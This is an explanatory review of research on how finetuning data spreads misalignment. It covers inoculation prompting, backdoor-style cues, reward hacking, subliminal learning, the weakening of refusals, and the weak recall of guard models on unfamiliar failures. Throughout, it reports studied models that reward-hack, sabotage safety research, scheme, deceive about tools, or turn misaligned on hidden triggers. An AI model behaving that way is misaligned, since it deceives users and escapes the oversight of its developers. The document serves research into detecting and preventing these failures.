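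Wang and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4o on human-written answers with no planted errors. Misaligned responses appeared after five to ten training steps, but only in models that had also become slightly incoherent. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users, and finetuning it on harmless human data made this worse.

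## Experiments that change the framing or source of the answers

Researchers have found that a model can learn different things from the same answer, depending on the prompt before it and which model wrote it. Developers who check a finetuning dataset mostly read the answers, which is therefore not always enough.

### Insecure code for a class

In a control for their insecure-code study, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure programs and rewrote only the users' messages, so that users requested the code for teaching. In one message, the user teaches a course on secure coding and needs vulnerable examples for students.

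GPT-4o finetuned on the original examples, in which the assistant adds security holes to a user's code without saying so, gave misaligned responses 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. Models finetuned on the rewritten examples, in which the user asks for the insecure code, did not become broadly misaligned, although the answers were the same. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the model perceives in the assistant, which deceives the user only in the original examples.

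The models trained on the rewritten examples still learned the flaw. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models wrote insecure code on programming tasks about as often as models trained on the original examples. The stated reason affected only how far the misbehaviour spread.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned this kind of reframing into a general method:

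1. Take the finetuning data as they are, unwanted trait included.
2. Add a system prompt to each example that asks for the trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
3. Finetune as usual.
4. Leave the system prompt out when testing or using the model.

Their simplest demonstration uses mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary finetuning teaches a model both habits. To keep the capitals and lose the Spanish, they added "You always respond in Spanish" to every example when finetuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a new system prompt asking for a helpful and concise assistant, 75% of this model's responses were in English and in capitals, a combination that appeared nowhere in its training data. A second model, which they inoculated against capitals, wrote Spanish with ordinary capitalisation 96% of the time. When the system prompt asked only for a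 helpful assistant, the first model wrote English in capitals only 35% of the time.

They then tried the "malicious, evil" prompt on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks, and odd tastes in art and music. In the third, the assistant says, for example, that it loves out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are harmless, but GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on them, while training on popular tastes did not have this effect. The same prompt greatly reduced misalignment from all three datasets, and the models kept the narrow habits they had learned.

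The prompt's wording has to fit the trait. On the insecure-code data, a prompt that described the assistant as a writer of code with subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. Calling the assistant "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, whereas "You are evil" reduced it much less.

Inoculation can also work on poisoned data. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, each with a trigger phrase in the user's message, with 6,000 secure programs without the phrase. Ordinary finetuning produced a model that misbehaved when the trigger was present. A training prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when "an unusual token" appears largely prevented this, and it could be written without knowing the trigger or which examples were insecure.

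They attribute this to the prompt making the trait less surprising to the model. SFT changes a model most when the model assigns a low probability to the training answer, and becoming more malicious in general is one way to make flawed answers more likely. If the system prompt already makes those answers likely, SFT has little left to change.

In a two-stage experiment, researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". They then finetuned it on German answers with the system prompt "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model answered in German as Bob too, despite the same prompt. The prompt's effect therefore depended on what the model had already learned about Alice. In a similar test with capital letters, though, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

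### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues studied only SFT. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used inoculation in RL, in a set-up close to the one Anthropic uses for its products. They trained models on coding tasks with graders that the models could fool. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

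Inoculation here meant a system prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models still cheated but their wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude. Ordinary safety training on chats worked less well. It removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained on some tests where the model acts as an agent, which the chats did not cover.

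Askin and colleagues report that filtering episodes with reward hacking out of the training data did not remove the later misalignment either. The filter may have missed subtle cheating. The remaining episodes also came from a model that had learned to cheat, and later experiments show that training on such episodes can be enough to cause misalignment.

Attempts to repeat the benefit of inoculation have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so a model had to cheat to pass. They scored misalignment as an average of ten measures. Five runs that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while inoculated runs scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. They also report that Golechha and colleagues, in an earlier replication, found no measurable benefit on the models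 they tested.

Other experiments test whether models stop cheating when the training prompt is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the prompt and almost never without it. This is only partly reassuring, because the models could still cheat and a single sentence was enough to trigger it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculation reduced cheating only partially and inconsistently.

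### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation and two other remedies remove misalignment or only make it depend on context. They asked the usual test questions with and without a cue from the training data. For models finetuned on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

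| Training | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

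In the last row, the cue was a request for class material. Models finetuned on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the same cue, so the request alone did not cause it. GPT-4o, the model used in the original study, reached only 0.3% when trained on the teaching data, so the educational control seems more reliable for GPT-4o than for its successor.

Mixing chats into the finetuning data lowered the rate on ordinary test questions to almost zero, but lowered the rate on cued questions much less. For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% reduced the cued rate by less than three percentage points. *Activation Oracles* also obtained low rates by adding chat data, but its ten test questions may not have contained the right cue. Training on chats after the insecure code lowered the cued rate far more, to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the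 cue.

Chats and programs look very different, which may make it easy for a model to learn separate behaviour for each. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which good and bad answers have the same form. All 6,000 examples are recipes, and a recipe contains poison only if the dish contains fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the finetuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes were inconsistent with always doing harm, but not with doing harm when the sea comes up.

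Inoculated models also have cues that trigger misalignment, and these are harder to guess. Tan and colleagues had found that "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back in a model they had inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Dubiński and colleagues got the same effect from "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not cause misalignment in GPT-4.1 before finetuning or after training on secure code. Their inoculated models gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time, depending on the system prompt.

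Their most extreme case mixed 90 harmless-looking answers that match details of Hitler's life, such as Wagner as favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the finetuned GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same unusual format as those answers. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", four of the ten models never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to close to 100%, higher than without inoculation. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the claim back in many runs. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only near copies of that prompt triggered the behaviour, so the range of triggers depends on details that nobody yet knows how to choose.

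Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts act as cues. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models were misaligned in 1.2% of responses with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt, though the second figure calls for caution because that prompt openly asks for malice. Across a range of prompts, they compared the model's internal state just before it answers with its average state on the training examples. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the prompts' text. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. A developer who has the inoculated model can therefore search for risky prompts more efficiently by comparing internal states than by comparing the prompts' wording.

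*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found similar cues when the training prompts contained an invented word for the unwanted context. Prompts that negated the word or replaced it with synonyms often still brought out misalignment. None of the cues had this effect before the model was finetuned on risky advice.

### Why the production result may still hold

Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why inoculation might work better in Anthropic's RL than in their own experiments, one being that a model in RL learns from text it wrote itself with the inoculation prompt in place. To imitate this in SFT, they trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt containing an instruction to answer falsely. When Qwen3-32B had written the answers, 21.6% of the trained model's responses to that prompt were misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the rate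 was 11.6%, and prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same way, but not Qwen3-32B.

Another difference is that the models in Anthropic's runs reasoned before answering. In a comparison using DeepSeek-V3.1, 6.3% of responses with the inoculation prompt were misaligned after training on final answers alone, and 3.1% were after training on the same answers with their reasoning. Written reasoning can include an innocent motive for each false answer, much as the teaching requests did for insecure code.

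The behaviour also matters. Cheating on a coding test may be less closely tied to malice in pretraining text than insecure code or a Nazi character is, and so easier to separate from malice. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding the inoculation prompt to finished episodes and then training on them with SFT. Misalignment persisted, especially on agent tasks, which agrees with the weaker results in SFT.

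These points make the production result plausible, but they don't show that it is free of hidden cues. The 75 to 90% reduction comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues did not run RL. A more direct check would repeat each test with the prompt restored, as *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does for models trained with SFT.

### Subliminal learning

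In all these experiments, a careful reader could find something odd in the data, even if only a taste for bad music. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a case where there seems to be nothing to find, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers.
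3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers of up to three digits and separators.
4. A second model, the student, learns from the remaining sequences through SFT, without the system prompt.
5. The experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal.

When Tan and colleagues repeated this with owls and about 30,000 sequences, GPT-4.1 named the owl 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Inoculation worked here too, since training prompts that mentioned loving owls blocked the effect. Strangely, a prompt about hating owls also blocked it, while one about loving birds did not.

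*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the strict filter in the original number experiments removed between 23% and 38% of the data. Askin and colleagues describe versions in which students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. Ordinary prose can also transmit traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased text faithfully, and students of GPT-4.1 nano picked up the preference despite strict filtering. Only two of the five preferences were transmitted strongly, and the paper cannot fully rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases.

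The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. A short calculation gives a reason. Let θ₀ be the parameters both models start from, and let finetuning have moved the teacher to θ₀ + δ, with δ small. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

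Δ = η Jᵀ J δ, so that δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore has a component towards the teacher's parameters, or at worst none, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different parameters, the outputs do not differ by Jδ for a small δ, and the conclusion fails. The calculation gives only the direction of one small step, so it does not show that the student will move far enough to change its favourite animal.

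It also assumes a finetuned teacher, whereas a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps explain that case. Removing a single direction from the prompted teacher's activations eliminated nearly all the transfer, and adding this direction to a model without the prompt produced transfer. In effect, the student learns to apply the same internal shift that the prompt caused in the teacher.

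Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* dropped it from the planned experiments because fewer than a fifth of 25 runs on five models transferred a measurable preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Its tests also show that results depend heavily on the random seed used to generate the numbers. Datasets from a flawed model may not all pass on the flaw, but a developer cannot tell from one clean result that the next dataset is safe.

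### When the teacher only scores the text

In SFT, the teacher both writes the text and supplies the lesson, so nobody can tell which of the two matters. Askin and colleagues separated them with two forms of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In off-policy distillation, the student goes through the teacher's responses and matches its probability for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself, and the teacher only reports how probable it would have found each token. The loss for a response of N tokens is

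Σᵢ [log π_s(xᵢ) − log π_T(xᵢ)],

where π_s and π_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token xᵢ, given the text before it.

Suppose a user asks where to keep emergency savings, and the student writes "cash", a word it gave probability 0.6 and the teacher would have given 0.2. The term is 1.1, and the update makes "cash" less likely. If the student instead writes a word it gave probability 0.1 and the teacher would have given 0.3, the term is −1.1, and the update makes that word more likely. Many such corrections can move the student towards the teacher even if the text contains no harmful sentences.

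The researchers made each teacher misaligned by training it on bad answers from one cell of their domain-by-task grid, and each student started from the same original model. For SFT and off-policy distillation, a language model filtered out misaligned responses, using stricter limits than in the final test. The table gives misalignment rates for students based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The teachers' average rate was 83.3%, and the original model's rate was 6.7%.

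| Method | Trained on varied everyday prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the everyday prompts, the student picked up more misalignment when it wrote all the text itself than when it copied the teacher's text. Perhaps the student occasionally wrote harmful responses, and training reinforced them. To test this, Askin and colleagues filtered a Qwen3-14B student's responses before each update, keeping 80 to 85% of them. After three passes, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

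The everyday prompts included requests for advice and critiques, and the researchers later tested the students on the same kinds of task. Some of the SFT result may therefore come from mildly bad advice that the filter let through. Mathematics solutions leave less room for bad advice, and training on them produced much lower misalignment rates, although the mathematics set had 7,500 examples per pass and the everyday set had 1,200. Even textbook solutions to the mathematics problems, which the teacher had not written, raised misalignment to 21.8% when a misaligned teacher scored them. The size of these effects is uncertain, because the paper gives two different rates for off-policy distillation on the teacher's own mathematics solutions, 31.8% in one place and 28.0% in another.

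Next, the researchers kept the same prompts but used one misaligned model to write the responses and another to score them. The student was Qwen3-14B.

| Scoring teacher misaligned on | Writer misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
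| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Changing the writer made little difference, but changing the scoring teacher altered the whole pattern of results. In these experiments, the teacher determined which tasks the student misbehaved on, and the student took on more or less of that misbehaviour depending on the choice of data.

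In the reverse experiment, Askin and colleagues distilled an aligned teacher into misaligned students, using the same answers that had caused the misalignment, and the students became aligned again. Someone who read only the text would have approved the data that spread misalignment and rejected the data that reversed it. This applies to distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In SFT the student learns only from the text, and harmful answers remain harmful.

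### What inspection and filtering can guarantee

A script can detect some faults exactly, such as a program altering its own test file, and filtering with that script guarantees that no such program remains in the dataset. But the filtered RL episodes of MacDiarmid and colleagues show that this does not guarantee how a model trained on the data will behave. Removing wrong medical advice or insecure code is still worthwhile, because a model that learns from them will repeat them.

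Reading prompts together with answers catches more than reading answers alone, because it shows whether the assistant had an innocent reason. But no reader would flag a fondness for recorder solos as a cause of misalignment. Subliminal learning limits what reading the data can catch in a more basic way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the parameters of teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. The paper presents this as evidence that the signal depends on the details of one model's parameters and has no meaning that a reader could recognise.

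The same paper found that a machine can sometimes detect a trace of the bias in the data. When the experimenters had biased the teacher by shifting its internal activity, the average update that the data would cause in the parent model correlated with the bias. This method checks what the data would do to a particular model and requires access to that model.

A record of where the data came from can help when reading the data doesn't reveal a problem. If developers know which model wrote or scored each example, they can test that model for misalignment before training on its output. The record has to include models that only selected examples, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that passes on a trait by selecting texts that the teacher model did not write.

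Developers still need to test the finished model, and they should base the tests on the training data. If the dataset contains code, they should request answers in code for some of the unrelated questions, and if training used an inoculation prompt, some tests should include that prompt. They should also test for more than the teacher's known trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also acquire related traits. A developer who does not know about the flawed examples will not know which cues to try, so a low misalignment rate applies only to the kinds of prompt tested.

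## Experiments on refusals and safety classifiers

Refusal training is a practical test of data coverage. Developers collect harmful requests of the kinds they know about and pair them with refusals. Users then make harmful requests of kinds the developers did not think of, and the model has to refuse those too.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes mismatched generalisation as one reason safety training fails. Pretraining covers a vast range of languages, formats and tasks, while safety training covers only a small part of that range. A model can therefore be skilled in a setting where it never learned to refuse. For example, a hypothetical assistant whose refusal data contain only chats without tools could be given a command line. It would know how to run commands from pretraining, but it would have had no training in refusing harmful requests there. Better pretraining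 can widen the gap by adding skills without adding refusals.

### Harmless finetuning weakens refusals

A model can also stop refusing requests that it had learned to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Finetuning raised the share of responses that scored 5 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

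Some categories, including malware and fraud, were consistently more vulnerable than others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these categories less well, though the imbalance could also come from pretraining text.

Later studies looked for features of harmless finetuning data that predict a greater loss of safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work concluding that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats do the most harm. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced safety in two models, though less than harmful data did. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) hypothesizes that refusals are more fragile when the new data resemble the original safety data, because the model learned to refuse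 on too narrow a range of cases.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of six datasets and measured how often three automated attacks got past the model's refusals. The average success rate was 18.8% before finetuning. Alpaca and three datasets on engineering, law and cybersecurity raised it by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points, while two harmful datasets raised it by 23.7 and 42.9 points. Success rates tended to be higher for datasets with longer answers, more toxic text and less varied vocabulary in the answers.

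These correlations are weak evidence about harmless data, because they mostly reflect the difference between the two harmful datasets and the other four. The p-value for answer length, below 0.001, corresponds to 18 independent data points (six datasets times three methods). With six independent points, the same correlation of 0.71 would have a p-value of about 0.11. The increases after harmless finetuning are also small in absolute terms. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 80 prompts, so the largest increase for a single method, 5 percentage points, amounts to four prompts.

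*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses in safety after finetuning on random Alpaca examples. Before this finetuning, some of the models had extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' set that led to an unsafe response.

| Model and extra refusals | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all parameters | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
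|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

A perfect score before finetuning did not protect the models. After finetuning on 100 harmless examples with all parameters trainable, the Llama and Qwen models with 256 extra refusals both did worse than the versions with none. The 10,000 refusals helped Llama but not Qwen.

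Finetuning with LoRA on 100 examples did far less damage. Pandey and colleagues used LoRA and stopped training early, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Guo and colleagues also trained more aggressively than Qi and colleagues, with five passes, a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weaken refusals more. Training on 100 examples also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0% when no extra refusals were included, so some of its failure may reflect general damage. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so it is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile.

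To find safer examples, Guo and colleagues then picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the parameters was least like that of harmful data. For Llama with 256 extra refusals, this lowered the unsafe rate from 83.0% with random examples to 54.2%. A different selection method lowered it to 61.8% but raised the rate from 63.4% to 70.6% in the model with 10,000 refusals. The choice of harmless data affected how much safety the models lost, but none of the selections prevented the loss.

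### Mixing in safety examples

A common remedy is to add refusals to the finetuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that when about 5% of the examples are refusals, a model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. They started from a model without safety training, so it had to learn the behaviour from the refusals as well as retain it.

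Qi and colleagues added some of the same safety data to Alpaca when finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of responses with the worst score was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more examples from the same source soon stopped helping, and the rate stayed far above the original model's 5.5%.

Safety examples worked better for Guo and colleagues, who used them after the harmless finetuning, than for Qi and colleagues. After finetuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring the unsafe rate back to 0%, and after 5,000, 50 were enough. The two studies also used different models and training settings, so the order of training may not be the only reason.

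Guo and colleagues argue that so few examples suffice because the finetuned model still detects harmful requests. They measured, layer by layer, how strongly the model's internal state favoured words that begin a refusal or a compliant answer. After finetuning, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew more. Starting the response with "I'm sorry" cut the unsafe rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 refusals, without retraining. They also copied the last layer's state from the original model into the finetuned one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal signal's lead. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its next token directly from that state.

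Safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in GSM8K finetuning for three models and found that improvements in safety generally came with more refusals of harmless requests. It also found a small number of well-chosen safety examples could greatly reduce unsafe responses, so a developer may not need a large share of them.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals to the harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, if a finetuning dataset mentioned email accounts only in requests that the assistant refuses, the assistant might also refuse to help users reset their own passwords. The paper's remedy is to train on harmless prompts written around the same parts. Generic harmless data did not work as well. In one RL experiment that used Alpaca as the harmless data, the refusal rate on a set of harmless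 prompts rose from 10% to 67%. Harmless examples have to resemble the refused ones to keep the model from learning to refuse anything about email accounts.

Finetuning data can easily miss the most useful examples when a model writes its own training answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples four responses to each harmless prompt that looks like an attempt to get around refusals, and keeps one that is not a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, the model would refuse all four times on about 0.1% of prompts, but it did so on 9%. The method drops those prompts, although they are the ones where the model most needs correcting.

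*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on safety answers that only refuse, answers that only explain what is wrong with the request, and answers that do both. Models trained on explanations alone had the lowest rate of needless refusals across datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

### MOOD: a benchmark with known gaps in the training data

Outsiders who experiment on released models rarely know which requests the developer used in safety training, so they can't tell which test requests are new to the model. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). It tests guard models, classifiers that read a conversation and estimate the probability that it is unsafe.

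Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure. They did this because failures that no commercial guard model has seen would be difficult to find, and developers would soon add any that were found to their training data. They took prompts from an existing dataset of conversations and had a language model answer with a specified degree of harmful intent. A judge model then scored how harmful each answer actually was, and they used the scores to label the conversations safe or unsafe.

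A judge checked for leakage by comparing samples of the training and test data with a description of each held-out failure. Between 92.8% and 100% of test conversations matched their descriptions. The table gives the matches in the guard models' training data and the share of failures that a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B detected.

| Held-out failure | Test conversations | Matches in training data | Detected |
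|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: prompts written to get around refusals | 583 | 2.9% | 46.3% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 1,458 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Secret use of a tool | 1,488 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Scheming: a hidden harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection | 1,006 | 0.4% | 37.1% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 0.3% | 49.9% |
| Controlling: subtly steering users into harming themselves | 1,499 | 7.8% | 82.7% |

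Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge. But if all the matches for controlling behaviour were real, the training set would contain about 6,600 such conversations. Controlling behaviour also has by far the highest detection rate, so it may be the least new of the seven.

The detection rate, or recall, depends on how readily the guard model raises an alarm. Feng and colleagues set the threshold t so that

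P(S(x) > t) = 0.01 for safe conversations of the same kind as the training data,

where S(x) is the guard model's score for conversation x. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that score above t. At this threshold, the model detected 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on, but averaged only 31.3% across the held-out failures. A random score would detect 1%, so the model was slightly worse than chance on insecure code and on deception about missing or failed tools.

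Only the finetuning data was restricted, and the underlying models' pretraining text may have included all seven failures. Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly after pretraining, and the low recall supports this. Larger models did somewhat better, with average recall rising from 29.5% for Gemma 2 2B to 38.8% for the 9B version and 40.4% for the 27B version, though this published average also includes the familiar unsafe conversations.

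### Training on more kinds of failure

Feng and colleagues next tested whether more varied training data would help guard models detect a kind of failure absent from that data. They trained seven guard models, each on the original training data plus one of the seven test sets. Adding one kind of failure sometimes improved detection of another, but often because the two were similar. For example, training on secret tool use raised detection of deception about missing or failed tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

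To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, they compared two ways of using the other six kinds of failure. The "union" uses six models, each trained on a different extra kind, and counts a conversation as detected if any of them flags it. The "all-but-one" model trains on all six extra kinds together. Both can benefit if one of the six kinds is similar to the one being tested, but only the all-but-one model can learn from the combination. The first three columns of results are for Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows how many of six models from the Gemma and Qwen families did better with all-but-one than with the union.

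| Held-out failure | Original training data | Union | All-but-one | All-but-one ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 2 of 6 |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | 4 of 6 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4 of 6 |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 2 of 6 |
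| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | 0 of 6 |

Detection of scheming improved in every model, most in Gemma 2 2B, where the union detected 36.1% and the all-but-one model detected 70.2%. For controlling behaviour, the combined training was always worse than the union, and in two models also worse than the original training data. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

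However, the comparison is somewhat biased against varied training data. Each of the six models in the union can wrongly flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so together they can wrongly flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model is limited to 1%. Some of the union's wins may come from this looser limit. The scheming result is more convincing because the all-but-one model won despite its stricter limit.

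The amount of data may explain part of the gain on scheming, because this experiment, unlike the string-rewriting ones, did not hold it fixed. The other six test sets contain 9,229 conversations in total, and the largest single one has 2,203. The gains on tool deception may have come from the model learning to be suspicious of tools in general. MOOD has no test set of harmless conversations with tools that would reveal this.

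### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

A monitor can also flag conversations because they look unlike its training data, whether or not they look unsafe. Feng and colleagues tried two main ways of measuring this. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text, after finetuning that model on the safe training conversations. The other uses the guard model's internal activations h. It computes the Mahalanobis distance,

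D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on safe training conversations. The distance is large when h differs from the mean in directions where safe conversations vary little. They add the measure of unfamiliarity to the guard model's score with a weight λ:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the held-out failures played no part in the choice.

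With both measures, this average for Gemma 2 9B rose from about 39% to 45%, and its average on held-out failures alone rose from 31% to 39%. The detection rate rose from 46.3% to 70.0% for jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 51.4% for scheming, but stayed below 3% for insecure code and both kinds of tool deception. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a failed tool barely changes it. The benefit varied between models. Qwen2.5 1.5B with both measures slightly outperformed the 32B guard model alone, at 36.7% against 36.0%, but Gemma 2 27B gained only 0.4 points.

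Flagging unfamiliar conversations also causes false alarms on harmless ones. Feng and colleagues tested this with 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none. With perplexity it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data for the distance measure cut the 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. A developer can do the same for other languages and formats, but only after someone has noticed the false alarms and checked that the conversations are harmless.

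The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to familiar conversations, so it does not count false alarms on unfamiliar ones. A simpler alternative is to let the guard model flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, which raises its average recall to 44.1% without any measure of unfamiliarity. Developers would need to know how much of their traffic is unfamiliar to tell which option causes fewer false alarms.

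### From guard models to the models they watch

An assistant has to avoid failures that a guard model only has to recognise. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, finetuned models still showed signs of recognising harmful requests while complying with them, which suggests that a model can recognise a failure without avoiding it. An assistant may therefore behave worse than a guard model's recall would indicate.

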